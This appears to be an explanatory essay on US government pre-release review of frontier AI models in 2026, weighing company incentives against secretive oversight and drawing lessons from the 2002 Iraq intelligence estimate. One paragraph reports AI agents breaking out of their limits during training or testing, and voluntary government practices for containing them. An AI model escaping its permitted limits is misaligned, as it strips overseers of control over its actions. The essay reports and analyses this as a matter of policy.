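| Is there a time limit? | Often | 30 days of government access | None announced |
| Can a company appeal? | Usually | There is no formal decision to appeal | Only to a very limited extent |

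The framework isn't a licensing system by itself. The export controls were stronger than a request, and they make any later request harder to refuse. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The release of GPT-5.6 was close to licensing in practice, because OpenAI had planned an open launch but waited until the administration agreed to one.

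But two cases in a single month are weak evidence of a permanent system. The government may have been improvising in June while the framework was unfinished. OpenAI later submitted Astra and called the review productive, and no reports have emerged of the government blocking another American model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the government's approach as intervening with individual companies without clear rules.

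The government has a good reason to want early access. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need 20 days to install a fix. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to 20 days to exploit those flaws. If the hospitals' suppliers get it a month early, they could fix most of the flaws before the public release. That protection is worth a 30-day delay, although the delay does nothing about foreign models that are almost as good. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

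None of this requires secret criteria. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials had hired no experts in advance and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approvals. Companies would in some ways be better off under a published licensing law than under the present arrangement, because they would know what the government wanted and could challenge a refusal in court.

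Large companies may prefer the current arrangement. Just Security argues that leading firms can gain more from influencing officials than from a law that applies equally to everyone, and that being a trusted partner would help them keep competitors out. It cites a law firm that advised its clients to approach agencies early so that they would be chosen.

### Why the state distrusts companies

Officials also have reasons to be cautious about what companies tell them. A company earns money from a model only after releasing it. If a new model would bring in a hypothetical $20 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost the company $600 million. The people who decide whether a safeguard works well enough usually know this, and a tester who relies on their account has to allow for that incentive. Commercial rivalry also affects what officials hear. The company that reported the loophole in Fable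 5 may have been worried about national security, pleased to cause trouble for Anthropic, or both.

Companies also control what the government learns about their mistakes. Agencies found out about some of the year's incidents with AI agents well after they happened, and OpenAI has warned British MPs that others may still emerge. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for companies whose agents break out of their limits during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. They are voluntary too, so a company can ignore them and hide an incident.

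A company may have good reasons to delay a report, because an early one can be wrong and can reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. But the government can't tell a careful company from an evasive one until the report arrives. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 probably made this worse, because companies that saw officials use Anthropic's refusals as evidence against it will be more reluctant to volunteer their own problems.

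Espionage is the other main worry. A secret that an agency shares with an AI company is only as safe as the company's staff and computers, and thieves have already stolen AI trade secrets from Google for China's benefit. Companies can reply that thieves also stole the NSA's Windows tool.

### The Iraq estimate

Agencies can also be wrong, and secrecy makes their mistakes harder to catch. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a joint classified assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate, in about three weeks while Congress debated a war with Iraq. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war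 judgements about Iraq's weapons.

One mistake concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy in large numbers. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought, correctly, that they were probably for small artillery rockets. The classified estimate adopted the CIA's view but recorded the specialists' disagreement. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, so readers couldn't know that these included the government's best experts on the subject.

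The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him, but the CIA had no chance to before the war. American analysts received his stories in about a hundred separate reports, and he later admitted he had invented the stories.

Counting one source several times can make a weak case look overwhelming. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a claim has a 9% chance of being true, or odds of about 1 to 10. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. With five independent reports:

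odds = 1/10 × 3⁵ = 24.3, or a 96% chance

If all five reports come from the same person, they count only once:

odds = 1/10 × 3 = 0.3, or a 23% chance

Analysts can avoid this error only if they know where each report came from, and rules that protect sources often keep this from them.

An outside check worked well on one piece of evidence, but it came too late. In February 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks the agency's experts established that the documents were forgeries, partly by comparing names and dates with public records. The agency announced this on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

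A secret judgement about an AI model could fail in the same ways. If the company that reported the loophole in Fable 5 had told three agencies, and each had passed the warning on without naming its source, officials at the Commerce Department might have mistaken one warning for three. Unlike an intelligence analyst in 2002, they could have checked quickly, because Anthropic or CAISI could have tried the loophole on the model within days if officials had given them the details.
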